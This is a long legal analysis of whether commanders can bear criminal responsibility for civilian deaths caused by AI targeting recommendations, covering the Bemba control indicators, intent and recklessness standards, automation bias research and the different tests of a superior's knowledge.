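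This argument is weaker than the one from the wording. The International Criminal Court's definition of effective control joins the three abilities with "or", and a general who can switch a system off can prevent some of the harm it would do. Buchan and Tsagourias also note that the trial judges in the Bemba case defined "repress" using words such as "restrain" and "keep or hold back". A commander can restrain a program by having the defect repaired or taking the program out of use. If discipline were the only obstacle, a court could probably overcome it.

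### The ten indicators from the Bemba case

In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2016), the trial judges convicted Bemba of crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic and, drawing on earlier cases, listed ten indicators of effective control. The International Criminal Court (2018) reversed the conviction on appeal, with two of the five judges dissenting. According to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, the acquittal depended largely on whether Bemba had taken all necessary and reasonable measures, and scholars still use the list of indicators.

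Buchan and Tsagourias think most of the indicators apply to autonomous cyber weapons. Spadaro replies that some make sense only for humans, and that the rest are decisions armies make about every weapon they own. The table applies the indicators to the general in the hypothetical case and the model that ranked the shopkeeper.

| Indicator of control | The general and the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
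| Official position and actual tasks | Her post gives her authority over the unit's equipment, including software | True of any weapon |
| Power to issue orders, including orders to fight | She can set the score, the area and the type of target, but the model cannot attack anyone | Carries over in part |
| Ability to ensure that subordinates follow orders | Her staff can test whether the output stays within her settings | Carries over |
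| Power to reassign units or change the command structure | She can move the model to another headquarters | True of any weapon |
| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline people, and to start investigations | She can replace the model and order a technical review, but cannot promote or discipline it | Carries over in part |
| Authority to send forces into the fighting and withdraw them | She can use the model in one campaign and not in another | True of any weapon |
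| Independent access to the means of waging war, such as weapons | The model is itself one of these means | Fails |
| Control over finances | She may be able to cut the model's budget | True of any weapon |
| Capacity to represent the forces in negotiations | The model has no interests for her to represent | Fails |
| Representing an ideology that the subordinates share | The model has no ideology | Fails |

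Of the ten indicators of effective control, only the ability to ensure compliance clearly applies to an AI system, and a sceptic can answer that artillery crews also test whether their shells land where they aimed them, though shells are not subordinates. But the number of indicators that apply does not settle the dispute, because prosecutors do not have to prove all ten, and some suit a rebel leader like Bemba better than an officer in a state's army. One indicator, for example, is whether the commander represents an ideology to the troops, but troops obey many generals who represent none in particular.

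In the row about weapons, the judges counted control over weapons as evidence of control over the fighters who need them. If the weapon were the subordinate, this indicator would be circular, because control over the weapon would be evidence of itself. A shorter list of factors from an earlier case, also in Case Matrix Network's collection, includes whether "materiel and human resources" were available to the accused. Both lists presuppose a difference between the people a commander leads and the things those people use.

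The trial judges also listed four signs that a commander lacks control: someone else has exclusive authority over the forces, the forces disregard orders, the chain of command is weak, or intermediaries come between the commander and the forces. Buchan and Tsagourias discuss programmers as possible intermediaries. Programmers within the chain of command usually strengthen a commander's control, because they keep her informed and can adjust the system for her. Programmers outside it could in exceptional cases count as commanders themselves, which matters mostly for vendors. If only the vendor can change a model, the commander may be able to do little more than switch it off.

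### Does the underlying crime have to be complete?

Even if a court accepted a machine as a subordinate, it would still have to decide whether the machine had committed a crime, which normally consists of a prohibited act and a mental element. Buchan and Tsagourias first consider the mental element. Under the Rome Statute, a person has knowledge if they are aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will normally follow. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon is aware of what its sensors detect, and that it can be certain of destroying a target if its code makes this the expected result.

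This argument is unconvincing because its standard for knowledge would also mean that a thermostat knows the room is about to get warmer. Spadaro objects that the mental element exists to establish blame, and only people can be blamed.

Buchan and Tsagourias prefer another argument, that for the purposes of superior responsibility, the subordinate need only carry out the physical part of the crime, such as an attack on a civilian network. They point out that a commander's duty to intervene begins before anyone has completed a crime, and that she need not know exactly who the perpetrators are. Courts have also applied the doctrine to inchoate crimes, such as attempts, where the intended harm has not yet happened. They also argue that a commander remains responsible even if the subordinate who killed civilians is not guilty because of mental impairment.

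The first of these reasons shows when a commander has to act, but it doesn't show that she is guilty if no crime occurs. Her ignorance of the perpetrators' names also gives little support. If soldiers shoot a row of bound prisoners, a court can infer that whoever fired did so deliberately, even if nobody ever identifies them. In an attempted crime, the final harm may not occur, but the person attempting the crime must still intend to commit it.

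Mental impairment is a harder case. Spadaro cites the legal scholar Chantal Meloni's distinction between justifications and excuses. A soldier who kills in self-defence is justified, so neither he nor his superior has done anything wrong. A soldier with an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, has acted unlawfully but is not to blame. On Meloni's view, his superior can still be responsible for failing to prevent the act. Buchan and Tsagourias build on this, but Spadaro answers that excuses apply in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never form the mental element.

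Her answer matters for human subordinates too. An officer who honestly mistakes a shopkeeper for a fighter has neither a justification nor an excuse in Meloni's sense. His mistake can mean that the mental element was missing, in which case there was no crime to excuse.

A rule that required only the physical act could also make commanders answer for many deaths that did not result from any crime. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, but civilians also die in lawful strikes on military targets and in accidents. These deaths can look exactly like the results of a war crime, and a court often cannot tell the difference without considering the attacker's state of mind.

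Finally, Buchan and Tsagourias argue that superior responsibility punishes a commander for neglecting her duty, not for her subordinates' crimes. They rely on the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2005 judgment in the case of another Bosnian general, Sefer Halilović. However, the judges wrote that the commander bears responsibility for his failure to act "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates". Buchan and Tsagourias' reading therefore changes what the commander is guilty of, but it doesn't by itself remove the need for someone else to have committed a crime.

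Spadaro's argument is stronger under current law. She quotes the scholar Guénaël Mettraux, who holds that the subordinate's offence must meet all the elements of the crime. Coco agrees that the doctrine requires crimes by subordinates and that machines cannot currently commit them.

### The person between the model and the strike

The case for a machine subordinate is even harder to make for decision-support systems. The weapons in Buchan and Tsagourias' article carry out the attack themselves, whereas Lavender only recommended people as targets and Maven only helped to plan strikes. A "digital subordinate" of this kind contributes neither the mental element nor the physical act of a crime, so even a court that agreed with Buchan and Tsagourias would find that the system had committed no crime.

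Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal is to call the system a "digital co-perpetrator" and treat the people who knowingly contributed to it as accessories. Their precedent is Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 of contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro, partly by supplying weapons. But Katanga helped human fighters who meant to commit crimes. Coco notes that aiding and abetting also requires the assistance to result in a crime, and there is no crime if a fully autonomous machine did everything by itself.

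Command responsibility for harm involving AI decision support does not require treating the AI as a subordinate, because the commander already has human subordinates. Coco distinguishes between violations that people commit with AI and violations that an AI system commits by itself. He calls classifying AI systems as subordinates "problematic", and he finds it unclear whether command responsibility would apply to a general who sends out an autonomous weapon despite its earlier errors. But he accepts that a superior can be responsible when human subordinates misuse AI to commit crimes, if the superior knew or should have known and failed to act.

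In the version of the hypothetical case where the major knows that some of the names belong to civilians and approves the strikes to fill his quota, the indicators of effective control that were hard to apply to the model apply normally to him. The general can give the major orders, check whether he follows them, discipline him, remove him from his post and refer him to military prosecutors. The major can satisfy every element of a war crime, even though software suggested the victims.

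The guilty subordinate may be someone other than the approving officer. If the analyst knew that the shopkeeper was a civilian and hid this from the major, she could be guilty of committing the crime through him, even though he was innocent. The general's responsibility could then be based on the analyst's crime.

Treating the people as the subordinates also makes the general's duties concrete. Spadaro suggests that a superior should have operators trained in how a system works, how it may malfunction and how to deactivate it. The superior should also decide how much automation to allow in each mission, limit where and when operators may use the system, and obtain reports on the attacks. Spadaro is writing about autonomous weapons, but these measures all make sense for a targeting model. They also cover much of what Scharf and Bazzy want to achieve by "training" the digital subordinate. The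 general has to take them because they help prevent crimes by her staff.

Effective control over the people involved must still be proved. In the Minab case, at least one analyst had recorded that the building had changed, but the information never reached the people who developed the target. Some of those involved may have worked for different agencies. An operational commander who cannot give orders to another agency's database staff, or have them punished, is unlikely to be their superior, even if the staff's mistake led to the strike. The same is usually true of a vendor's engineers.

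Scharf and Bazzy's digital subordinate adds little to the duty to discipline, which they shift from the software to the people behind it. If one of those people is under the general's control and has committed a crime, that person is her subordinate and the ordinary doctrine applies. If none of them has committed a crime, she has nobody to punish for one. The proposal therefore makes a difference mainly when every human subordinate is innocent, and in those cases there is no underlying crime. Scharf and Bazzy do not explain how the system could commit one, and they write that AI lacks "the capacity for agency or intent".

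Their preference for adaptation by judges also raises a problem of fairness. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Lawyers can argue about whether this also covers the rules on who is responsible for a crime. Either way, a defendant could reasonably complain that nothing in Article 28 had warned her that "subordinates" included software. Their article appeared in 2026 and seems to have drawn no published reply, but Spadaro's earlier objections apply to most of it.

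None of this solves the original version of the shopkeeper's case, in which the analyst and the major may both have been honestly mistaken. Requiring a guilty subordinate also gives a general a bad incentive, since her officers are less likely to commit a crime she could be held responsible for if they know less about the model's errors. Concealing the errors might not protect her, however, because she could be directly responsible for a crime of her own if she knew that particular strikes would hit civilians.

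Spadaro considers whether to change the law so that superior responsibility no longer requires a crime by a human subordinate. States could amend the Rome Statute, adopt a new treaty or gradually change customary law through their own practice. She doubts that such a change would be useful, because it would make whoever was nominally in control liable without enough regard to personal fault. Coco says that lawmakers could choose strict liability, which would make commanders answer for any failure of an AI system, but that reading such a rule into existing law would be a stretch. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability because they want to keep some requirement of fault.

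Existing law can still cover some repeated errors. Spadaro argues that the first malfunction of an autonomous weapon may not be a crime by its operator, but afterwards both the operator and the superior are on notice. If the operator then uses the faulty weapon again, with the state of mind that the crime requires, the superior may be responsible for not preventing it. To avoid this, she might have to take the weapon out of service until it is fixed. The same could apply to the general and the major once they learn that the database contains phones that have changed owners. But they can know this without knowing that the next name on the list belongs to a civilian, and the International Criminal Court has interpreted its default standard of intent as requiring virtual certainty about the consequences. The general's responsibility then depends on how much doubt the major can have about a recommendation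 before approving it becomes a crime.

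## When does a person who acts on a wrong recommendation commit a crime?

In practice, a prosecutor has to settle the major's guilt before turning to the general, because the general usually isn't liable as a superior unless the major committed a crime. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) reaches much the same conclusion about subordinates who lacked a guilty mind because they trusted a machine too much. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes this as a responsibility gap, in which a person relies on an algorithm and nobody has the state of mind that the crime requires. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting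 system. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about snipers, artillery and militias.

### What the crime requires

The war crime closest to these facts is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, under Article 8 of the Rome Statute. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, a companion document, requires that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting, and that the accused intended those civilians to be its object. Lawyers can dispute whether a person supervising an autonomous weapon "directed" an attack. That is less of a problem with decision support, because no attack happens until the major authorises it. The difficulty is in showing that he intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

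Under Article 30 he must also be aware that the people in the house are civilians, and suspicion is not enough. In 2009 the judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba required something close to certainty.

Judges can infer intent from the facts. In the cases of Katanga and another Congolese militia leader, Bosco Ntaganda, they treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence that the attackers meant to hit civilians. But Coco points out that the accused must at least have known that civilians were present. Scholars disagree about whether this knowledge is enough. Héctor Olásolo would convict an attacker who accepts civilian deaths as a necessary consequence of his main purpose, while Kai Ambos thinks that the attack must aim at harming civilians. This dispute won't often decide a case about a wrong recommendation, because an officer who believes the recommendation does not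 know that he is attacking civilians.

A model may also identify a military target correctly but fail to detect civilians nearby. The relevant crime is then launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A footnote in the *Elements of Crimes* requires the accused to have actually judged the harm excessive. An officer who trusted the software's estimate of zero civilians never made that judgement, so automation bias may mean he did not commit this crime either.

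Additional Protocol I is less strict about intent. It prohibits "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets that word to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The commentary describes a reckless person as someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this interpretation in the cases of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and Pavle Strugar, whose troops shelled Dubrovnik. A court that applies the tribunal's standard could therefore convict an officer whom the International Criminal Court would have to acquit.

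States can go further and punish negligence under their own criminal law. Under the American Model Penal Code, a template for legislators, negligence is criminal only if it is a "gross deviation" from reasonable care.

### Honest mistakes

An officer who mistakes a civilian for a fighter can normally rely on Article 32, the rule on mistakes of fact, because he can't knowingly attack civilians while believing they are fighters. But some mistakes make no difference. If he meant to kill one civilian and the missile killed another, he still intended to attack a civilian.

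An honest mistake rules out knowledge even if it is unreasonable. Its unreasonableness matters only as evidence, because the more unreasonable a belief is, the less likely a court is to accept that the officer really held it. A mistake can also defeat a charge of recklessness if it kept the officer from seeing any risk. It does not defeat a charge of negligence if a reasonable officer would not have made it.

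Tim McFarland, a scholar of weapons law, has proposed treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge. A wilfully blind person realises that a fact is highly probable but deliberately avoids confirming it so that he can later deny knowing it. Coco reports that no International Criminal Court decision has endorsed this. He adds that even if a court did, the person could still lack the separate intention to make civilians the object of the attack.

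### Three officers, one building

Suppose a model labels a building as a barracks, but the army that built it left two years ago and displaced families live there now. Three officers receive the same recommendation.

The careful officer opens the file, compares two satellite images and asks when anyone last confirmed what the building was used for. Her intelligence staff say an informant confirmed it last month. The informant was wrong, and the families die. She did not know they were there and, after those checks, had no particular reason to doubt the label. She is not guilty under the Rome Statute or the recklessness standard. A charge of negligence would probably fail too, unless a reasonable officer would have done more.

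The hurried officer approves the strike in about 20 seconds, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each of Lavender's names. He reads the label and sees no warning. If he really believed that the building was a barracks, he has not committed the Rome Statute crime. Whether he was reckless depends on whether the possibility of error occurred to him. An officer who trusts the software completely therefore has a better defence than a colleague who briefly thought "this could be wrong" and approved the strike anyway, even though the colleague was more thoughtful.

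A prosecutor would reply that nobody who clears dozens of targets a day can believe they are all right. This is a good argument if the officer had seen earlier corrections or knew the system's error rate, but the prosecutor would still have to prove what he knew. A negligence offence would avoid most of this problem. Authorising a lethal strike without asking any questions looks like a gross deviation from reasonable care, at least if the officer had time to ask.

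The warned officer's staff have told her that 41% of the former military buildings the model marks as active turn out to be in civilian use. She approves the strike without further checks. A 41% risk is well short of near certainty, so the International Criminal Court would probably not find that she knew the building was in civilian use. But her conduct closely fits the ICRC's description of recklessness. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian, which makes it hard for her to call the risk justified. Coco reaches a similar result for a general who dismisses concerns about false positives before an autonomous weapon destroys a school. That general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator if recklessness is enough under the applicable law.

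Her position would change if she knew that the model mislabelled nearly every such building. Some scholars argue that a person who uses a system in conditions where it predictably fails knows that harm "will occur in the ordinary course of events". No court has said how high the error rate must be. Her position would also change if she sent a drone and saw what looked like soldiers, because the 41% figure applies to buildings that nobody has checked.

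| Officer | Rome Statute | Recklessness standard | Negligence, where a national law punishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: checked and believed the label | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Hurried: approved in seconds | Not guilty if the belief was honest | Guilty only if he saw the risk | Probably guilty |
| Warned: knew of frequent errors at such sites | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |

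### A hundred strikes

Approving officers seldom approve only one strike. Suppose that each approved target has a 5% chance of being wrong and that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of 100 targets are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

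On average, five of the 100 strikes will be wrong. The chance of at least one error passes 50% at the 14th strike and 99% at the 90th. An officer who understands this is nearly certain that the campaign will hit a wrong target. Does he therefore know that any particular strike will hit one?

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) conclude from Lavender's reported error rate of about 10% that Israel accepted "not only the hazard, but even the virtual certainty" of attacking people it was not allowed to attack. They argue that this breaches the law of war and, where it amounts to a war crime, also makes individuals criminally responsible.

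A simpler example supports their view. Suppose a grocer learns that one bottle in a crate of 100 contains poison, and he sells them all. Each customer's risk was only 1%, but it would be absurd for him to claim he didn't know someone would die. Criminal law doesn't generally require a killer to know which victim he will kill. A prosecutor might also try to treat the whole campaign as a single attack. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that Additional Protocol I defines an attack without specifying when one begins and ends.

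The case against starts from how the crime is defined. The customer's death is a consequence of the grocer's act, and under Article 30 the grocer only has to be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Whether the people in a building are civilians is a circumstance of the attack, so the officer has to be aware that they are civilians. At each of the 100 approvals, he thinks it 95% likely that they are not. He also does not intend civilians to be the object of any of the attacks.

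The campaign argument is also too broad, because all weapons and soldiers have error rates. If a weapon hits the wrong target once in 1,000 uses and an army uses it 5,000 times, the chance of at least one error is 99.3%. An army that cut its error rate from the original 5% to 0.1% would then be in nearly the same position as the careless one, only because it fought a longer war.

The objections succeed if the charge concerns a single strike and the court applies the Rome Statute. But the calculation still matters for recklessness, because an officer who knows the figure can hardly claim that error never occurred to him. A 5% rate does not settle whether the risk was justified. SIPRI finds that nobody can say in the abstract whether an autonomous weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate.

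The person who can be nearly certain of a mistake may also be someone other than the approving officer. If ten officers approve ten targets each, each officer has only a 40% chance of approving at least one wrong target. Only someone who sees the whole campaign can be 99.4% sure that it includes a wrong target, and that person is more likely to be the general.

Independence is a strong assumption too. If all 100 targets came from one file with a 5% chance of being obsolete, there would be a 5% chance that every strike was wrong and a 95% chance that none was. At least one wrong strike would no longer be nearly certain, although the average number of errors would still be five. Errors may instead cluster by type of site. Suppose 90 of the targets are active bases with a 1% error rate and ten are former military buildings with a 41% error rate. The average is again 5%, but an officer who has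 heard only the average will underestimate the risk of error at a former barracks by a factor of about eight. So the warned officer's specific knowledge counts against her more than any figure about the campaign as a whole.

### Do honest mistakes need AI to go unpunished?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who also advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, thinks critics exaggerate how new the problem is. Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that a soldier who "attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime, whether or not a computer was involved. The same is true of a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. He thinks an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the gap that exists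 when states use only human soldiers. He expects machines to eventually misidentify fewer targets, so the gap might even shrink. His argument is about autonomous weapons, but it applies at least as well to decision support, where the mistake of fact is clearly a person's.

Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) that a standard based on risk would better cover a person who knowingly accepts that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians. But she found that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together. Working with the machine changes what a person, such as the hurried officer, notices and thinks about, and so affects whether he consciously accepts a risk at all.

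In her 2025 reply to Heller, Bo accepts that honest mistakes already go unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable. She objects to comparing human errors with machine errors as if they were separate. Developers choose and label the data, the system shapes what officers see, and officers then act on it, so one wrong strike can involve errors by all three. She also doubts that anyone can measure whether the gap has grown, because armies publish too little about their human error rates.

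Bo cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how the word "mistake" can hide all this. In their description, the person who prepares the target feels the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the information was good. Everyone blames the intelligence, and nobody feels responsible. In some aviation accidents, by contrast, investigators and the public blamed the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. Bo fears that courts could likewise put all the blame on the last person to touch the system. She expects the mental element for these crimes to shift towards the risks that a person could foresee and understand.

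Heller is right about current law. If the major honestly believed the label, it doesn't matter whether a model or a tired analyst supplied it. His comparison is less convincing when AI changes the number of attacks. Suppose an army without AI strikes 100 targets and gets 10% wrong, and with AI it strikes 1,000 and gets 5% wrong. The error rate has halved, but wrong strikes have risen from 10 to 50. If all the mistakes are honest, five times as many now go unpunished. Bo is right that states chose the high threshold and could change it. The American law professor Jens David Ohlin has proposed a new offence of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime". But Bo's 2021 article suggests that such an offence would cover the warned officer but often not the hurried one.

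Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies to Bo on other points but does not answer her argument about accountability. He calls her concern about automation bias "entirely reasonable", but says the bias is a problem only when the machine's recommendation is wrong. When the recommendation is right, people can do harm by ignoring it. This matters when an army decides whether to adopt a system, but it does little to help an officer on trial for acting on a wrong recommendation.

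### What experiments show about trusting machines

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, particularly in aviation. Coco summarises a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick that compared people doing a task with a computer aid to people doing it without one. The aided group did better when the computer worked properly but worse when it made an error, even though they were free to ignore it. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots trusted automated systems such as engine-fire detectors too much, even when they knew the systems could fail.

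Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert. The second error resembles what reportedly happened before the Minab strike, when some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Later reviews found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and can be unconscious. It is more common when people have several tasks or machines to watch, and when the machine is usually right. A targeting model that is correct 95 times out of 100 may therefore get less scrutiny than one that is correct 60 times, and its rare errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

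*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias in a national security setting, using a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants completed an identification task. The experiment varied the task's difficulty, whether the advice came from a human or an AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be, and each of these affected the results. Background knowledge of AI also mattered. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

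The participants were members of the public, and nobody died if they got an answer wrong, so the experiment can't show how often a trained targeting officer would accept a bad recommendation. It also measured what participants already knew about AI instead of training them, so it doesn't show that a short course would make officers' judgment worse. But the results do give armies a reason to test whether their courses work.

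Evidence from combat is thinner, and Amoroso and colleagues still describe it as anecdotal in 2026. The best-known case dates from March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for an Iraqi missile. The crew were poorly trained for the task and had about a minute to decide. They accepted the system's identification and fired, killing both airmen. Distrust can also lead to deaths. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, reportedly in part because the crew disregarded a correct computer assessment.

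Amoroso and colleagues also describe pressures that laboratory experiments rarely reproduce. They cite an anonymous source in the Israeli military's targeting division, who said that superiors judged its staff by how many targets they produced. An officer can expect personal blame if he wrongly rejects a recommendation, but he can blame the software if he accepts a bad one. Accepting may therefore be the safer choice for an officer worried about his career. A court should not treat a choice made for that reason as an unconscious bias.

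### Does a known bias excuse the officer?

Automation bias helps an accused officer only if the crime requires that he knew a fact or saw a risk, and the bias kept him from doing so. An unconscious bias can do this, and an expert witness could make the claim believable by citing the experiments with pilots.

But the same research can also count against the hurried officer. Suppose he took a course on automation bias last year and learned that people under time pressure approve wrong recommendations, and that a glance at the screen does not count as a check. If he remembers this while approving his fortieth target of the day, he knows that he is probably not checking anything and will approve the model's errors along with its correct recommendations. That looks like recklessness, as when a driver knows he is falling asleep and keeps driving. The driver may not notice the pedestrian, but he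 knew about the danger when he chose not to stop.

The comparison with a drowsy driver is limited because the driver can pull over, while an officer may have orders to clear the list by noon. General knowledge about human psychology is also weaker evidence of awareness than a warning about a particular kind of building. The pilots in the 1998 study knew that their systems could fail and still trusted them too much, so a lecture on the subject doesn't prove that the officer had the risk in mind when deciding. Training should still count as evidence of awareness, and count for more if it was recent and specific and if the officer had a practical way to slow down or refuse.

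A rule like this strengthens the general's incentive to keep her officers ignorant. A negligence offence would weaken that incentive, and Coco suggests that lawmakers consider one with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Some early experiments found less automation bias when people had to answer for their decisions, although other researchers dispute this. Coco also mentions the simpler measure of making officers explain in full why they accepted a recommendation, which would make it harder to approve a target in 20 seconds.

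Punishing the officer alone could still be unfair. Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, argues that armies can put good people in situations where they have little chance to act well, and that the public then wants to punish them when civilians die. In her account, a poorly informed person is morally to blame only if he kept himself uninformed. The hurried officer did so if he had time to open the file and chose not to. If the general's quota left him 20 seconds for each name, he had much less choice, and the general may have known more than he did about the likely errors.

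## When should a commander have known?

Even if the general knew more than the major about the model's likely errors, that would not be enough for superior responsibility. Software can make many mistakes without any officer committing a crime, and Article 28 requires that she knew, or on the applicable test should have known, that her forces "were committing or about to commit such crimes".

### Three tests of knowledge

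The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda convicted superiors who "had reason to know" of crimes. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a digest by the body that took over the tribunals' remaining work, collects the main rulings. In the leading one, a 2001 ruling on the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, the appeal judges held that a superior had reason to know if he had some general information that would put him on notice of possible unlawful acts by subordinates. The information can be oral and doesn't need to include details of any particular crime. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers have a violent character or were drinking before a mission. A superior who had such information meets the standard even if he never read it.

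A commander is responsible only if information available to him would have put him on notice, not merely because he failed to look for it. At the trial of Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor, the judges treated criminal negligence as a separate basis for convicting a superior. The appeal judges ruled in 2002 that this was an error, and advised courts not to describe superior responsibility in terms of negligence at all. Two years later, the judges in the appeal of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić called the question settled.

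That information can point to a fairly modest risk. Pavle Strugar's troops had shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik before, and the trial judges found that he knew of a real risk that they would do it again. They thought this was not enough because the risk had to be strong. The appeal judges disagreed in 2008, saying the information only had to be alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies a broader test to military commanders, who are responsible if they "should have known". The ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), which confirmed the charges against Bemba, describes this as a lower fault element than the statute's usual requirement of intent and knowledge. As Buchan and Tsagourias explain, the judges also held that superiors have an active duty to find out what their troops are doing, "regardless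 of the availability of information at the time". Commanders who never ask can therefore be guilty even if they received no warning.

The legal authority for this duty to inquire is weak. A commentary on International Justice Monitor complained that the pre-trial judges had relied on the Blaškić trial judgment without noting that the appeal judges in that case had rejected the passage in question. This damages the pre-trial judges' reasoning more than their conclusion, because the Blaškić appeal judges rejected reading "had reason to know" as "should have known", and Article 28(a) says "should have known". But the judges at Bemba's trial did not deal with the issue, so the duty still rests on a preliminary decision. In a separate opinion published by the ICC in 2018, two of the judges who acquitted Bemba on appeal called "known" and "should have known" "fundamentally different", so a prosecutor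 would be unwise to treat them as the same accusation.

For civilian superiors, the narrower test in Article 28(b) is whether they "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. The tribunals applied the same "had reason to know" test to mayors and generals.

The tests differ most when a superior has not read the evidence. An unopened report on a general's desk can be enough to meet "had reason to know" and "should have known", but not "conscious disregard". If there is no report because the general never sent an inspector, when any careful commander would have, her case meets only "should have known".

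### The gap between an error and a crime

A commander might know that the model sometimes names civilians as targets and that strikes based on its output have killed civilians. She could know both and still not know that an officer approved a strike with the state of mind that makes it a crime.

Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in the Bosnian town of Foča where guards beat and tortured detainees. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that information about beatings alone would not give him reason to know of torture, because torture requires a prohibited purpose. He also needed information, even if only general, that alerted him to the risk that guards were beating people for such a purpose. In a 2014 judgment, the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges cited this ruling and another, which held that a commander must have reason to know of the facts that make the conduct criminal. When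 a subordinate officer approves a strike on civilians, one of those facts is what that officer believed about the people being targeted.

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that, under the Blaškić ruling, knowing what an autonomous cyber weapon could do is not notice of crimes. They are right, but the line they quote in support, that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough, comes from the part of the judgment about ordering crimes. For superior responsibility, the later Strugar ruling shows that the risk need not be high. Reading a system's documentation still doesn't give a commander notice, because the documentation describes what the system could do rather than a risk that crimes will be committed.

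Buchan and Tsagourias are more willing to find that a commander should have known of crimes. They say she should have known if her weapon mistook a civilian network for a military one in training, if a technical report found its software defective, or if the press reported its erratic behaviour. She could also be at fault for not installing an update that would have helped it tell the two kinds of network apart. These conclusions follow easily only if the weapon is itself the subordinate, because the warnings are about the weapon's errors and not the conduct of human subordinates who use it.

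Evidence about the subordinates can sometimes help a prosecutor show that a commander should have known of their crimes. Suppose the general forwards the error report to the major's unit, then sees from the logs that its officers still approve the same kind of site in 20 seconds. She now knows that they have seen the warning and apparently don't care. If recklessness is enough for this crime, she has information about possible crimes. If the officer must have known that the people were civilians, she would need something more, such as a complaint that he had read a file identifying them as civilians. A superior's knowledge of earlier crimes can also help. In the case of Enver Hadžihasanović, the appeal judges held that knowing of past offences and failing to punish them does not prove that a superior knew of later ones, but it may alert him to the risk. They noted that soldiers are likely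 to take a failure to punish as acceptance.

Under the duty to inquire, an error report can also give a commander reason to investigate her officers. Scharf and Bazzy add that the duty prevents her from relying unreasonably on her subordinates' assurances. But if the major honestly believed every recommendation he approved, even the most thorough investigation would have found only bad data and tired people. There would have been no crime for the general to know about, whichever test of knowledge applied.

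### Three messages to the general

Suppose the major approves a strike on Friday although he has read a file showing that only civilians live in the house. He is one name short of his quota. He did the same thing twice last month, and the system's logs show that he opened the files both times. The general knows nothing of this. On Monday, she received one of the following messages:

- **Message A.** Of the 1,000 targets the unit approved last month, 50 were wrong, an error rate of 5%.
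- **Message B.** In tests, the model was wrong about 41% of sites whose records were more than five years old, and about 1% of other sites.
- **Message C.** Last month, officers in the major's unit skipped a required check for a second source, and the strike killed civilians.

No international court has decided a case like this, so the answers below are predictions. The last column replaces the general with a civilian superior, such as the head of an intelligence agency, who receives and reads the same message.

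| Message | "Had reason to know" | "Should have known", 28(a) | "Consciously disregarded", 28(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: overall error rate | No | Possibly | No |
| B: errors cluster at old records | Probably not | Probably | No |
| C: officers skipped a check | Probably | Yes | Probably not |

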